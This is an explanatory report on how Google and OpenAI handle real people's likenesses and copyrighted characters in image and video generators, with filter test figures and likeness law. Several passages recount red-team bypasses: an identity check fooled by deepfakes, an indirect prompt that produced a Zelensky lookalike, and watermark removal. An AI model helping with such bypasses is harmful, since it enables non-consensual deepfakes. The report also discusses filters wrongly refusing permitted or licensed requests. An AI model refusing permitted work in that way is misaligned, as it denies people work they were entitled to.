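Google's rules for real people differ between its image and video models. Imagen is a family of image models for developers. Nano Banana is the nickname of the image models in Gemini, Google's rival to ChatGPT. Veo makes videos. In May 2026, Google launched a newer video model, Gemini Omni, to replace Veo in the Gemini app, though developers could still use Veo.

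Google's most specific rules are in its instructions for developers, which include a setting, personGeneration, that controls whether a model may depict people.

### The person-generation setting

Suppose the greeting-card company from the earlier example starts selling printed cards and uses Imagen to draw them. As the operator, it can choose one of three values, which Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* defines as follows:

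| Value | What Imagen may draw |
|---|---|
| allow_all | People of any age |
| allow_adult | Adults only, "including celebrities" |
| dont_allow | No people or faces |

If the company doesn't choose, Google's default applies. This is allow_all for Imagen 4 and allow_adult for most of the other models.

Google used to have the opposite rule for celebrities. In a September 2025 copy of the same page, Google Cloud said that allow_adult excluded them and that "Celebrity generation is not allowed for any setting." By February 2026, Google Cloud had changed the wording to "including celebrities". The older copy comes from another website and may have been out of date, so Google could have made the change before September. Google does not appear to have announced the change.

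OpenAI began allowing its image generator to depict public figures in March 2025, but it gave them a form for opting out. Google later started allowing depictions of celebrities too, and its page doesn't offer them a way to opt out.

A singer who doesn't want to appear on birthday cards therefore has to ask the card company. None of the three values allows ordinary adults but excludes celebrities, so the company can either block every face, which would ruin most of its cards, or write its own filter for her name. She would also have to ask every other business that uses Imagen, if she could find out which ones do.

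Google says less about Nano Banana. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI V1 API*, a reference for developers, lists a similar setting for images, which distinguishes adults from children but does not mention celebrities. If the developer does not specify it, "the model will decide" whether to draw people. For Gemini's image generation, Google Cloud bans sexually explicit images, hate speech and harassment, among other things. A picture of a president eating ice cream breaks none of these rules, so Nano Banana can probably draw one, but Google does not say so explicitly.

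### Veo's celebrity filter

Google is stricter about video than about images. Besides the person-generation setting, Veo has a Celebrity filter that rejects requests for "a photorealistic representation of a prominent person". Google Cloud described the filter in August 2025 and still had it in November 2026. Google therefore kept this rule for videos while dropping the one for Imagen's pictures. The filter covers only photorealistic videos, so an obvious cartoon of a prime minister might pass.

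Google can exempt a customer's project from its filter for prominent people by putting the project on an allowlist, but the celebrity cannot grant an exemption. In *Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter*, a developer called Xerost wanted to sell short videos of an artist and had a signed licence from the artist and their agency that covered AI video. When Xerost uploaded the artist's photo to Omni through Google's developer platform, the system rejected it before generating any video because it showed "certain prominent individuals".

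Xerost asked whether Google had any way to verify the licence. A reply on the forum suggested contacting a sales representative. According to this account, the artist's consent made no difference unless Google separately agreed to an exception. In Sora, the same artist could have given permission by recording a cameo and letting everyone use it.

A company may need Google's approval to make Veo videos of its own founder. In *Request Allowlist Access for Veo 3.1*, a company says it wanted to make training videos of its founder, who had agreed to them, but Veo rejected his photos. The error message the company quotes does not identify the filter responsible.

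The celebrity filter can also block requests that aren't meant to show a celebrity. The developer who started the thread *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity* asked for a close-up of "John Smith's determined face", with short brown hair and a sharp suit. The developer had chosen the allow_adult setting and the loosest safety threshold, but Imagen 3 blocked the request and returned a code that Google's table for Veo lists under Celebrity. Several famous men have been called John Smith, so the name alone may have triggered the filter.

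These complaints show that the filter makes mistakes and that it still applies when the person depicted has consented. They can't show how often it fails to recognise a real celebrity, because a developer whose request goes through has no reason to complain. Google's table gives no error rates either.

### Children and regional limits

Veo's Child filter rejects videos of children unless the operator has chosen allow_all, which may require Google's approval. *Blocked from Paid Video Feature (Veo/Imagen) due to Allowlist Error 17301594* describes one customer's attempt to get that setting. The customer's free support plan did not allow technical tickets, and Google's support chat could not change the restriction. Imagen 4, by contrast, allows children by default.

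The available settings for generating people also depend on location. According to a reply to matstops in *VEO 3.1 safety reasons explanation*, operators in the EU, the UK, Switzerland, the Middle East and North Africa can use only allow_adult with Veo 3 and 3.1. Veo 2 also offered dont_allow there and used it by default. In *Any chance Veo2 lifting restrictions on using human images?*, a user in Spain quotes an error message telling them to "use an image without people".

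The software doesn't always match these instructions. In *Request allowlist access for Veo 3.1 person generation* (2026), a developer reports that Veo rejected `allow_adult` as unsupported in July, even though Google's instructions made it the only valid value for the regions above.

Agentpedia's *Why Gemini Omni Flash Refuses Your Clips* says that Omni users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK can't edit videos they upload or use images with minors in them. It also says that Omni does not support "certain recognizable people", but is inconsistent about whether this applies everywhere or only in those places. For Google Vids, a video editor, Google (2026) extended the ban on editing non-AI videos to Texas and Illinois. Google gave no reason, but it may be that both states have laws on collecting biometric data, such as face scans.

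The May 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) contains no rule against making a still photo speak, although Agentpedia also attributes such a rule to the model card. The card says that Omni can change people's speech in videos and that Google is restricting this ability for now. It mentions "advanced production filters" but does not explain how they treat public figures.

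### Other people's photos

Gemini users can upload up to five images and ask for a video. According to Google's *Generate videos with Gemini Apps*, they must have the rights to the images and must not violate other people's copyright or privacy. Google may close the accounts of users who break these rules, but it doesn't describe any check that the people in a photo have agreed to its use.

Sora's attestation was slightly more direct because it mentioned the consent of the people shown. If Ana took the picture of Ben herself, she may think owning the copyright is enough. The privacy warning should make her reconsider, but it doesn't tell her to ask for Ben's consent.

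### Recording an avatar

Google lets people appear in their own AI videos through avatars, which are digital copies of a user's face and voice. It launched avatars on YouTube Shorts in April 2026, as PetaPixel's *YouTube Shorts Now Lets Creators Clone Themselves in Videos* (2026) reported. The following month, it brought them to the Gemini app and Flow, a tool for making and remixing AI videos. The press report *Google Makes It Easy to Deepfake Yourself* compares avatars with Sora's cameos.

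The recording process is much like Sora's. In Gemini, users scan a QR code with a phone and record their face and voice. The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model* says they have to speak a series of numbers aloud. Google's *Create and use an avatar in Gemini Apps* requires users to be at least 18 and to make the recording themselves, and tells them to keep other people and pictures of faces out of the background. Like Sora, Gemini does not appear to ask for an identity document.

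The main difference from cameos is that Google lets only the account holder make videos with their avatar. If Ana wants Ben's avatar in a birthday video, Ben has to make the video. This stops strangers from using his avatar in fetish videos, as they did with Katie Notopoulos's cameo, but it also prevents the shared jokes that made cameos popular.

YouTube lets other people remix published videos that contain avatars. According to YouTube, the owner can turn off video remixing, which also deletes existing video remixes. On Sora, revoking a cameo apparently didn't remove the videos already made with it.

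Deleting an avatar removes the recordings of the user's face and voice but leaves published videos online. YouTube also deletes an avatar automatically if its owner makes nothing new with it for three years. Google does not offer avatars in Gemini in the EEA, Switzerland or the UK, and Tubefilter reported that YouTube was not offering them in Europe either.

Avatars are optional. Google said in its announcement that users could continue uploading their own photos instead. A user can therefore still upload a photo of someone else, and that person can't prevent it by keeping their avatar private or by never making one.

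### YouTube's search for copied faces

Ben can do more if Ana posts the video on YouTube. Likeness detection, a separate feature from avatars, looks for altered or AI-generated videos of people who have signed up. Drawing on instructions from YouTube and details from Search Engine Journal, the process works like this:

1. Ben opens YouTube Studio, the dashboard for people who run channels, and agrees to let YouTube search for his face. He must be over 18 and own or manage a channel.
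2. He scans a QR code with his phone, submits a government-issued photo ID and records a short selfie video while making the movements YouTube asks for. Verification can take up to five days.
3. YouTube makes a template of his face from the selfie video and from videos he has uploaded. It searches each new upload once for faces that match.
4. YouTube lists possible matches for Ben to review, with each video's title, upload date, channel and number of views. Editors of his channel can review them too.
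5. Ben can ask YouTube to remove a video for violating his privacy, file a copyright request if it copies his own footage, or archive the match and leave the video online.

YouTube does not grant every removal request. It considers factors such as whether the clip is parody or satire. Its reviewers may see a still from Ben's selfie video to help them find him in the clip. YouTube then emails him the outcome.

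YouTube's identity check is stronger than Sora's because it requires an official document. But this means people already worried about misuse of their faces must provide more personal information, a trade-off that TechRadar called counterintuitive. YouTube can keep the selfie video, legal name and face template for up to three years after the person last signs in, unless they withdraw consent or delete their account. To find an enrolled person, YouTube also scans the faces of everyone else in new uploads, including children. It says it discards those scans immediately and can't identify people who haven't enrolled.

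YouTube scans each video only once, when it is new, so the search probably won't find a deepfake that somebody posted the week before Ben enrolled. He can still report such a video himself. The system searches for faces but not yet for voices, although YouTube said it was working to add them in 2026. It can also list real footage of Ben, which YouTube won't remove under its privacy rules just because he is in it.

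All of this starts after somebody has made a video and uploaded it. Blocking matches, which YouTube could do by November 2026, may keep a video off the site, but it doesn't stop anyone from making one. If Ana sends her clip to friends in a private chat, YouTube never scans it.

Google owns both YouTube and Gemini, so it could check Gemini's videos against the same face templates before showing them to users. YouTube doesn't say that Google does this. It also promises to use the selfie video only for identity checks and likeness detection, unless the person separately agrees to help improve the detection models. Google would therefore probably need new permission from Ben before using his template to stop Gemini from generating him. Many enrolled people would presumably give that permission.

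### Who can enrol

YouTube first offered its likeness detection tool to a limited group. In autumn 2025, it extended the tool to everyone in its Partner Program, which lets creators earn money from their videos. Creators could already report AI fakes through YouTube's privacy process. Amjad Hanif, a YouTube vice president, said in Axios' *YouTube expands likeness detection to all creators* (2025) that the new technology would "scale that protection".

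YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* announced a likeness detection pilot for government officials, political candidates and journalists, which began in March 2026. Hollywood celebrities followed in April and could take part without a YouTube account, according to Malwarebytes' *YouTube wants your face to fight deepfakes*. In May, YouTube began opening the tool to all adults willing to provide a selfie and an ID. The tool's instructions still require a channel, so Ben would have to create one even if he didn't plan to post anything.

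YouTube's instructions include no figures for enrolment, matches or successful removal requests. Ben can't conclude much from an empty list of matches either. It may mean that nobody has made a deepfake of him, or that YouTube missed one, which YouTube acknowledges can happen.

### Disney's demand

On 10 December 2025, a day before announcing its deal with OpenAI, Disney sent Google a cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand to stop infringing its copyrights. According to The Verge's *Disney google copyright infringement cease and desist*, Disney named Gemini, Veo, Imagen and Nano Banana in the letter and called Google a "virtual vending machine" for infringing works. Disney's examples included AI images of Yoda and Darth Vader.

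Disney said it had raised the problem with Google for months and that the infringement had only increased. TheWrap's *Disney Sends Cease and Desist Letter to Google Alleging Copyright Infringement* reports that Disney also accused Google of refusing to adopt protective measures that its competitors already used. Disney demanded that Google stop copying and distributing Disney's works and prevent further infringing outputs. Like CODA in its request to OpenAI, Disney also raised training, and it wanted Google to identify which Disney works it had used to train its models.

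Google first took down dozens of AI-generated videos with Disney characters, according to Android Central's *Disney hits Google with a cease-and-desist over AI copyright claims*. In a statement quoted in HotHardware's *Disney Hits Google With Cease & Desist Claiming AI Copyright*, Google said it trained its AI on public data from the open web and pointed to two existing controls, Google-Extended and Content ID.

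Neither Google-Extended nor Content ID would stop Gemini from drawing Elsa, the heroine of *Frozen*. Google-Extended lets website owners tell Google not to use their pages to train Gemini, but Disney can't apply it to a fan's website with Elsa drawings. Content ID is YouTube's system for fingerprinting recordings, so it doesn't recognise new pictures of her.

By February 2026, Gemini and Nano Banana had begun refusing prompts for Disney characters, as Android Authority's *Good luck using Nano Banana to fake your Disney vacation* reported. A request for Elsa produced a message about "concerns from third-party content providers". But the block was incomplete, according to informal tests in WDWNT's *Google Gemini Blocking Disney-Related Generative Content, But Testing Proves Otherwise*. The timing and wording of the refusals suggest that the letter caused the change, but Google does not appear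 to have confirmed this.

If so, Disney in effect opted out by sending a legal threat. Google does not appear to have published the list of works Disney asked for, promised to stop training on them, or offered other owners a form for blocking a character in Gemini. An illustrator who finds her cartoon hedgehog in Nano Banana's pictures can also write to Google, but she can't threaten a lawsuit on Disney's scale.

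## How well did the controls work when tested?

WDWNT's informal tests showed that Google's block on Disney characters sometimes failed, but they used too few prompts to measure how often. OpenAI has published figures for several of its own tools, based on hundreds or thousands of prompts. Most of these figures measure how well its software caught sexual, violent or hateful content. They are much less useful for judging whether it followed the wishes of the people and companies whose faces and characters appeared.

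### OpenAI's figures for Sora

For the Sora 2 system card, OpenAI collected thousands of prompts written to produce banned content. It ran them through a "helpful-only" version of the model, which tries to do whatever the user asks. It then tested whether Sora's safety software would have blocked the resulting videos.

The card reports recall, which is the share of violating videos that the software blocked, and the share of harmless videos that it let through. OpenAI needed both measures because a filter that blocked every video would have perfect recall but let no harmless videos through.

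For sexual content that used a real person's likeness, recall was 98.40%, and the software let through 97.60% of harmless videos. Out of 1,000 violating videos, it would therefore have missed 1,000 × (1 − 0.984) = 16. Out of 1,000 harmless ones, it would have blocked 24 by mistake. The same sum for every row of OpenAI's table gives these results:

| Type of content | Violating videos missed, per 1,000 | Harmless videos blocked, per 1,000 |
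|---|---|---|
| Sexual, with a likeness | 16 | 24 |
| Sexual, without a likeness | 40 | 38 |
| Self-harm | 3 | 54 |
| Violence and gore | 49 | 30 |
| Banned political persuasion | 45 | 13 |
| Extremism and hate | 32 | 9 |

The software missed fewer sexual videos when they used a real person's likeness, perhaps because of the extra classifiers OpenAI ran on videos of real people. But the figures cover only the check on finished videos. Sora also refused many prompts before generating anything, so the whole system probably stopped more bad requests, and more harmless ones, than the table shows.

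### The figures for ChatGPT's image tools

OpenAI's system card for Images 2.0 reports what the prompt check and the image check each caught. An AI grader decided which images broke the rules, using the consensus of ten judgements. Combined recall is the share of rule-breaking images that at least one of the two checks caught.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated from adversarial prompts | 3,112 | 6,944 |
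| Images that broke the rules | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the image check | 598 | 357 |
| Caught only by the prompt check | 60 | 49 |
| Combined recall | 658 of 685 (96.1%) | 406 of 464 (87.5%) |
| Missed | 27 | 58 |
| Missed, as a share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

Recall was lower in thinking mode, where the checks missed one violating image in eight. But OpenAI had trained thinking mode to turn bad requests into harmless pictures, and it produced so few violating images that OpenAI had to run the prompts more than once to collect enough. The share of all images that were both violating and missed was almost the same in the two modes. The violating images that thinking mode did produce may also have been harder to spot, though OpenAI doesn't say so.

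For Images 2.5, OpenAI stopped reporting recall and instead reported the share of all test prompts that ended with the user seeing an unsafe image. That share was 1.09% for Sunburst and 1.41% for Flare, the two models in the release, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. None of these differences was statistically significant, so they may be due to chance.

The 1.64% for Images 2.0 isn't comparable with Sora's figure for sexual videos with a likeness, though both work out at about 16 in 1,000. Sora's figure is out of 1,000 violating videos, while the figure for Images 2.0 is out of 1,000 prompts, most of which produced a safe picture. The two cards for ChatGPT Images also give different figures for Images 2.0. In April, the checks missed violating images in about 0.9% of cases, and in September the figure was nearly twice as high. OpenAI probably used harder prompts the second time, but neither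 card explains the difference.

### From test prompts to ordinary use

OpenAI warns in both cards that its prompts do not represent what users normally ask for. The testers were trying to get banned images, whereas most people want a birthday card or a picture of their dog. Recall therefore can't tell anyone how many bad videos an app lets through in a day. That also depends on how many people ask for them:

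missed videos = all videos × share that break the rules × (1 − recall)

Suppose an app makes a million videos a day and one in 1,000 is a sexual video of a real person. Software with Sora's recall of 98.4% would miss 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.016 = 16 of them a day. If the rate were one in 100, the same software would miss 160. OpenAI did not publish the numbers needed to make this calculation for Sora.

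An app that does little to block requests for sexualised deepfakes can produce them in very large numbers. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) describes a Canadian privacy investigation into sexualised deepfakes made with tools from the social network X and xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok. The commissioner's report cited news estimates of about 1.8 million sexualised images since 29 December 2025, with more than 6,000 an hour by 8 January, but the commissioner declined to settle on an exact number. If the 1.8 million estimate is right, a filter that caught 98.4% of the images would still have missed about 29,000.

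The recall figures also overstate how well the controls stop persistent users, because they describe one video at a time. Someone who wants to humiliate an ex-partner may keep trying after a refusal. If each attempt had an independent 1.6% chance of success, a person who tried ten times would have about a 15% chance of getting at least one video through. In practice, attempts aren't independent, and a provider can suspend someone who keeps trying.

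### What the Sora table left out

OpenAI's table for Sora has no row for people shown without their consent or for copyrighted characters. A harmless-looking video of someone dancing, made without their consent, would have broken OpenAI's rule on likeness but none of the rules in the table. OpenAI asked its outside testers to look into likeness use but didn't publish a success rate.

Consent is harder to grade than nudity because a video can show that someone is naked but not whether they agreed to be in it. OpenAI had found a way around this problem for celebrities two years earlier.

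DALL·E 3 banned all public figures, so any recognisable one in a picture was a failure. OpenAI wrote 500 prompts that asked for public figures, then used software and human reviewers to identify the faces in the results. An early version showed public figures in 2.5% of the images, and this fell to zero after OpenAI added more safeguards. Even with no failures in 500 independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6%.

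OpenAI also tested 500 early-user prompts that it had found likely to produce pictures of public figures. About 0.7% did. ChatGPT refused 33.8%, the image system refused another 29.0%, and the rest produced pictures without public figures. These more realistic prompts gave a slightly worse result than the invented ones, which is a reason to be careful with tests that use only invented prompts.

OpenAI could have run the same test on Sora by choosing a few hundred living celebrities who had not made cameos and counting how many Sora could still generate. That would have measured the kind of failure Bryan Cranston complained about. A similar test was also possible for copyrighted characters, but none of these four cards includes a figure for them.

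### NewsGuard's test of false claims

Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025), in *OpenAI's Sora*, tested the app for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. They asked Sora for a video of each of 20 false claims that had spread in the previous weeks. If Sora refused, they reworded the request up to twice. Sora made videos for 16 of the claims, 11 of them on the first attempt.

NewsGuard was testing Sora's handling of misinformation, not its likeness controls. It left out six claims about named public officials because Sora was supposed to block those. The test was also small, and NewsGuard could not work out why Sora refused four of the tested claims, including one about vaccines and cancer.

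NewsGuard's result doesn't contradict OpenAI's 95.52% recall for banned political persuasion, because most of NewsGuard's videos were fake news reports, which may not have counted as political persuasion. When asked about the test, OpenAI cited its ban on misleading people through impersonation, scams or fraud, and said it acted when it detected misuse.

Two of the videos told false stories about real companies. In one, a supposed Coca-Cola spokesperson announced that the company would stop sponsoring the Super Bowl, although it isn't a sponsor. The other showed Delta Air Lines removing a passenger for wearing a MAGA hat. Delta had no obvious way to refuse in advance, because a company has no face to record as a cameo and a false story about an airline doesn't have to copy any of its characters.

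### When the software did not recognise the owner

NewsGuard also tried a few times to generate videos of public figures. Sora refused prompts that named the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, but on 10 October 2025 it accepted an indirect request and produced videos of a man who looked like him. The same request failed from several accounts on 15 and 16 October. Indirect requests for Donald Trump and Elon Musk also failed. OpenAI may have fixed the filter between the tests, or the filter may have been inconsistent.

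Other users had found gaps even earlier. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that some of the clips that became popular in Sora's first 24 hours had got past its likeness protections. Cranston's case is another example of such a gap.

The most systematic evidence on recognition comes from still images. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 image models in March 2026, including models from OpenAI and Google. It used 1,809 prompts, nine for each of 201 celebrities, fictional characters and company logos. Only some prompts named the subject. An AI model then judged whether each picture contained something recognisable.

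Eleven of the 14 models were private, and the researchers used them through their providers' services. All eleven refused some requests because of protected material, but at widely varying rates. All 14 readily produced recognisable celebrities, characters or logos. Logos were refused least often and appeared most often, so Coca-Cola would probably have had as little protection in an image tool as it did in Sora.

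Most of the study's authors work for Sony's AI research company, and Sony, which owns many characters, has an interest in stronger blocking. The study also counts what appeared in the pictures, whether or not the company's rules allowed it. By March 2026, for example, Google's instructions for Imagen expressly allowed celebrities, so a recognisable Taylor Swift from Imagen would not have been a failure of Google's controls. On the other hand, Hoag and colleagues warn that their prompt wording may have triggered more refusals than ordinary requests would.

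404 Media reported that Sora's copyright guardrails were still failing after OpenAI tightened its rules for characters, and blamed the material used to train the model. Better training data might not have solved the problem. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) gives examples from an image model trained only on photographs whose Creative Commons licences allow reuse. The model still drew recognisable versions of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader and Iron Man.

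The paper also shows pictures from the training set that it labels as Spider-Man and Mickey Mouse, so the model was apparently trained on images of both. A photographer can license a photo of someone dressed as Spider-Man, but that license doesn't cover the rights to the character. The paper's examples were selected, so they don't show how often the model draws such characters. But they are a reason to check generated pictures even when a provider has been careful about its training data.

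### When the wrong person passed the identity check

Ostrovsky (2025) reported in TIME's *OpenAI's Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes* that the company Reality Defender got past Sora's identity check within 24 hours. The company impersonated chief executives and entertainers and succeeded with every likeness it tried.

If somebody did this to Ben, Sora would treat the impostor as Ben. The impostor could open the cameo to everyone, and Sora's permission check would work correctly but rely on the impostor's consent instead of Ben's. This is worse than an ordinary recognition failure because one successful fake could let many people make videos of Ben. If Ben had never installed Sora, he would have no account where he could find and delete them.

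Reality Defender and OpenAI disagreed about how hard the attack was. Ben Colman, who runs Reality Defender, said "any smart 10th grader" could work out which tools to use. OpenAI replied that the researchers had built "a sophisticated deepfake system" and that it was continually strengthening Sora. Reality Defender sells software that detects deepfakes, so it benefits when such attacks sound easy. TIME's report doesn't give the number of people Reality Defender impersonated, and success with "every likeness" would be stronger evidence if there were 50 than if there were five. Even so, OpenAI did not deny that the check had failed.

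OpenAI has not published an error rate for the check. Judging how well it worked would require knowing how often it accepted impostors and how often it rejected real users, as it did Ulanoff on his first attempt.

### When owners allowed more than they realised

Sometimes the controls worked as OpenAI designed them but still allowed bad results. Katie Notopoulos opened her cameo to everyone, so her settings allowed a stranger to make her look pregnant. Public Citizen's *Urgent Demand for the Immediate Withdrawal of Sora 2 Video Generation Model* (2025) lists several other kinds of fetish video that users made from real women's cameos, none involving nudity.

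OpenAI's test might not have counted such videos as failures. A grader could even have classified the pregnancy video as harmless and correctly allowed.

Jake Paul had much more reason to expect strange videos, since he was a celebrity and had invited everyone to use his face. Scientific American describes clips of him giving make-up tutorials, shoplifting from Taco Bell and robbing a 7-Eleven. On 8 October, he threatened to sue in a TikTok video. Paul could afford a lawyer, and the cameo had brought him a good deal of attention.

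These are individual cases, and nobody seems to have surveyed cameo owners about what they thought they were agreeing to. A study could have shown people the four audience settings, asked what they thought each one allowed, and then shown them typical results. If many users who chose "everyone" were surprised, OpenAI could not have fixed the problem with better filters alone.

### When copies left the app

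Once a clip was copied outside Sora, the cameo owner could no longer delete it, but the watermark could still show viewers that it was fake. NewsGuard removed the watermark with a free tool in about four minutes. This left a slight blur where the watermark had been, which many viewers would not notice.

Many users appeared to believe some Sora videos were real even when the watermark was left in place. NewsGuard found three such videos, which supposedly showed police detaining and pepper-spraying antifa protesters and got millions of views on X, Instagram and TikTok.

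Chatbots are an unreliable way to check whether a clip is AI-generated. The Decoder reported another NewsGuard test, in which analysts showed three leading chatbots 20 Sora videos based on false claims. Grok failed to identify them as AI-generated in 95% of cases, ChatGPT in 92.5% and Gemini in 78%. OpenAI, which made both ChatGPT and Sora, says it has internal tools that can trace a video back to Sora, but the public could not use them through ChatGPT.

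OpenAI's recall figures only cover the process up to when a user receives a video, so they don't include copies outside the app. A clip that was acceptable in Sora because Ben had agreed to it as a joke between friends can also become harmful when somebody reposts it as real.

### Harmless requests that the filters refused

Filters can also fail by blocking harmless content. In OpenAI's Sora table, the self-harm filter did this most often and would have blocked 54 of every 1,000 harmless videos. It also caught the largest share of the videos it was meant to block, which suggests that OpenAI chose to block more harmless videos in order to miss fewer harmful ones.

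In ordinary use, wrongly blocked videos could easily outnumber correctly blocked ones. If an app handled a million videos a day and one in 1,000 broke the rule, 999,000 would be harmless. Blocking 2.4% of those would stop almost 24,000 harmless videos, while 984 of the 1,000 bad ones would be caught. The real ratio was probably better, because ordinary videos, such as one of somebody's dog, are likely to be easier to judge than the harmless examples in a safety test.

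OpenAI knew that refusals like those 404 Media reported about a week after Sora's launch annoyed users. The company said that "overmoderation is super frustrating" but that it was important to be conservative while the world adjusted to the technology (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2025, *OpenAI accused of ‘consistent and dangerous pattern’ rushing product to market*).

A filter can even block a request that would protect someone. *VisualErase* (2026) reports two attempts in September 2026 to have a GPT-based image service make Taylor Swift unrecognisable in a photo. On the first attempt, the service rejected the finished picture. On the second, it rejected a reworded request under its public-figure category. Two requests can't establish a pattern, but they show that the service still had a category for public figures, which OpenAI's recent safety cards don't explain.

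Nobody appears to have measured how often apps refuse requests that an owner has permitted, which is the mistake that matters most to owners who want to take part. Xerost's licensed artist had this problem with Google. OpenAI's score for harmless videos could have included a separate row for these refusals, based on ordinary requests from users whom people had approved to use their cameos.

### Public Citizen's call to withdraw Sora

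On 10 November 2025, Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, wrote to Sam Altman to demand that OpenAI take Sora 2's apps, website and API access offline until the company had worked with legal experts and civil rights groups on firmer limits. The group sent copies of the letter to Congress and the Federal Trade Commission.

The letter drew heavily on the evidence above, including Cranston's complaint, Reality Defender's attack, NewsGuard's test and Notopoulos's article, so it doesn't add much independent evidence. But it makes a fair case that Sora's problems were broader than any one of those reports suggested. Public Citizen went too far when it called the safeguards "non-existent in practice", because Sora refused several of NewsGuard's requests for public figures and users were complaining about how much it blocked. The evidence indicates that the safeguards were unreliable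 and that OpenAI fixed some of them only after people had complained.

In CyberScoop's *Advocacy group calls on OpenAI to address Sora 2's deepfake risks*, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had "multiple guardrails intended to ensure" that Sora could not generate living people who had not made a cameo and given consent. The spokesperson said the cameo feature was "fully opt-in", with video and audio verification, and that owners could revoke access or remove videos at any time. The company also mentioned its watermarks and tools for tracing videos.

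Public Citizen had complained that the system often didn't work as OpenAI intended. OpenAI's reply accurately described how the system was meant to work, but OpenAI gave no figures for unauthorised likenesses or failed identity checks. It also didn't mention Reality Defender, whose test had cast doubt on the verification it cited. OpenAI kept Sora online after the complaint.

J.B. Branch, who wrote the letter, also told Ortutay and O'Brien that OpenAI's agreements with King's family and with Cranston were "all well and good if you're famous". The tests, too, focused on prominent people. DALL·E 3's results cover public figures, Reality Defender impersonated executives and entertainers, and Hoag and colleagues chose celebrities. No published test seems to have measured how often users upload photos of private people like Ben without their consent.

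## What does the law require?

Ben's permission mattered in Sora because OpenAI chose to require it. No general US federal law requires an AI app to get people's consent before depicting them. State laws mainly protect a likeness against particular uses, such as advertising. Newer laws in the US and Europe cover intimate images or face and voice data. Copyright law comes closer to requiring permission in advance, but courts are still deciding how its exceptions apply to AI.

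### The right of publicity

Whether someone has violated a person's right of publicity usually depends on how they used the likeness. New York's Civil Rights Law requires written consent to use a living person's name, picture or voice for advertising or trade. California's Civil Code applies when someone knowingly uses a likeness on products or in advertising, and sets minimum damages of $750. Ben would have a strong claim in either state if the greeting-card company put his face in an advertisement without asking. He would probably have no publicity claim against Ana if she used his face in a birthday clip for a few friends, even if he disliked it.

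The outcome of a claim against the provider is harder to predict. Ben could argue that the company uses his face in a video app that it sells by subscription. The company could reply that it sells a general tool and that Ana chose the face.

The right can cover an imitated voice as well as a recording. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), a federal appeals court let the singer Bette Midler sue over a car advertisement in which a former backing singer imitated her. An advertisement with a cat speaking in Bryan Cranston's voice would raise the same problem.

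*Forgiveness Before Permission* points out that some states have no right of publicity at all. The others leave room for news and satire. California's statute exempts news, public affairs, sports broadcasts and political campaigns, and the First Amendment protects much other speech. For art and entertainment, California courts ask whether the work turns the likeness into something new. In *Comedy III Productions v. Gary Saderup* (2001), an artist lost a case over T-shirts he sold with a realistic drawing of the Three Stooges. The rock band No Doubt won a similar argument against the video game company Activision in 2011. The band had licensed digital copies of its members, but players could make them perform other artists' songs.

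A realistic AI video of a singer performing on stage looks a lot like the No Doubt case, but a video of a president melting during a speech about the climate is much easier to defend.

### Laws on digital replicas

Some states also protect people's likenesses after death. In a 1982 case about a company that sold plastic busts of Martin Luther King Jr., Georgia's Supreme Court held that his right of publicity survived his death. His estate therefore had some legal basis for its complaint to OpenAI, although most of the Sora clips were not advertisements or merchandise.

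Whether heirs have a right to control the use of a dead person's likeness can depend on the state where that person lived. A federal appeals court ruled in 2012 that the company controlling Marilyn Monroe's estate could not claim that right under California law because her executors had maintained that she lived in New York. At the time, New York did not recognise the right after death.

California now has one of the strongest laws. Since January 2025, anyone who produces or distributes a digital replica of a dead personality in a film, video or sound recording without permission can owe the heirs at least $10,000. The protection lasts 70 years after death. It covers much more than advertising and would have given Zelda Williams's family a plausible claim, but the law exempts satire and parody, among other uses. Heirs have to register their claim with the state before they can recover damages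 for a use. The law would not cover Ben's late grandfather unless his likeness had commercial value when he died or because of his death.

In New York, protection lasts for 40 years after the death of a performer or personality who lived there. In December 2025, the state strengthened the consent requirement for digital replicas of dead performers. In both New York and California, a contract clause that lets a producer replace a living actor's work with a replica can be unenforceable if it doesn't give a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the actor had no lawyer or union to negotiate it.

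Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, expressly protects voices, including simulated ones. It also covers companies that supply a tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce a particular person's likeness or voice without authorisation. This could apply to a website built to clone one singer. A general video generator has many other functions, so its provider has a good argument that this part of the act does not apply.

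Denmark's government took a broader approach in a bill it published in 2025. The bill would let anyone object when somebody publishes a realistic digital imitation of their appearance or voice without consent. Protection would last for 50 years after death, and its exceptions include satire and parody. The government proposed to put this right in the Copyright Act, even though a face is not a created work. The bill covers only imitations made available to the public, so it would not apply to a clip that Ana never shared. The government originally planned for the rules to start on 31 March 2026, and the final law may differ from the bill.

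### The NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act, a bill still before Congress, would give everyone in the United States a federal right over digital replicas of themselves. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* counts the May 2026 version as the fourth in about three years. According to Radio Ink's *Senate Panel Advances NO FAKES Act to Protect On-Air Voices* (2026), the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June, though three Republican senators raised free-speech concerns and Ted Cruz wanted to protect political satire. The last action listed by BillTrack50 (2026) is the bill's placement on the Senate calendar on 24 June. Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

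The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), a substitute text prepared by Senator Chris Coons, defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated and "highly realistic" representation that people can readily identify as a particular person, so the bill would not cover rough cartoons. A living person could license the right to their digital replica for up to ten years at a time, in a signed document with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. For a minor, the limit would be five years, and a court would have to approve the licence. Union agreements covering digital replicas would be exempt from these licensing rules.

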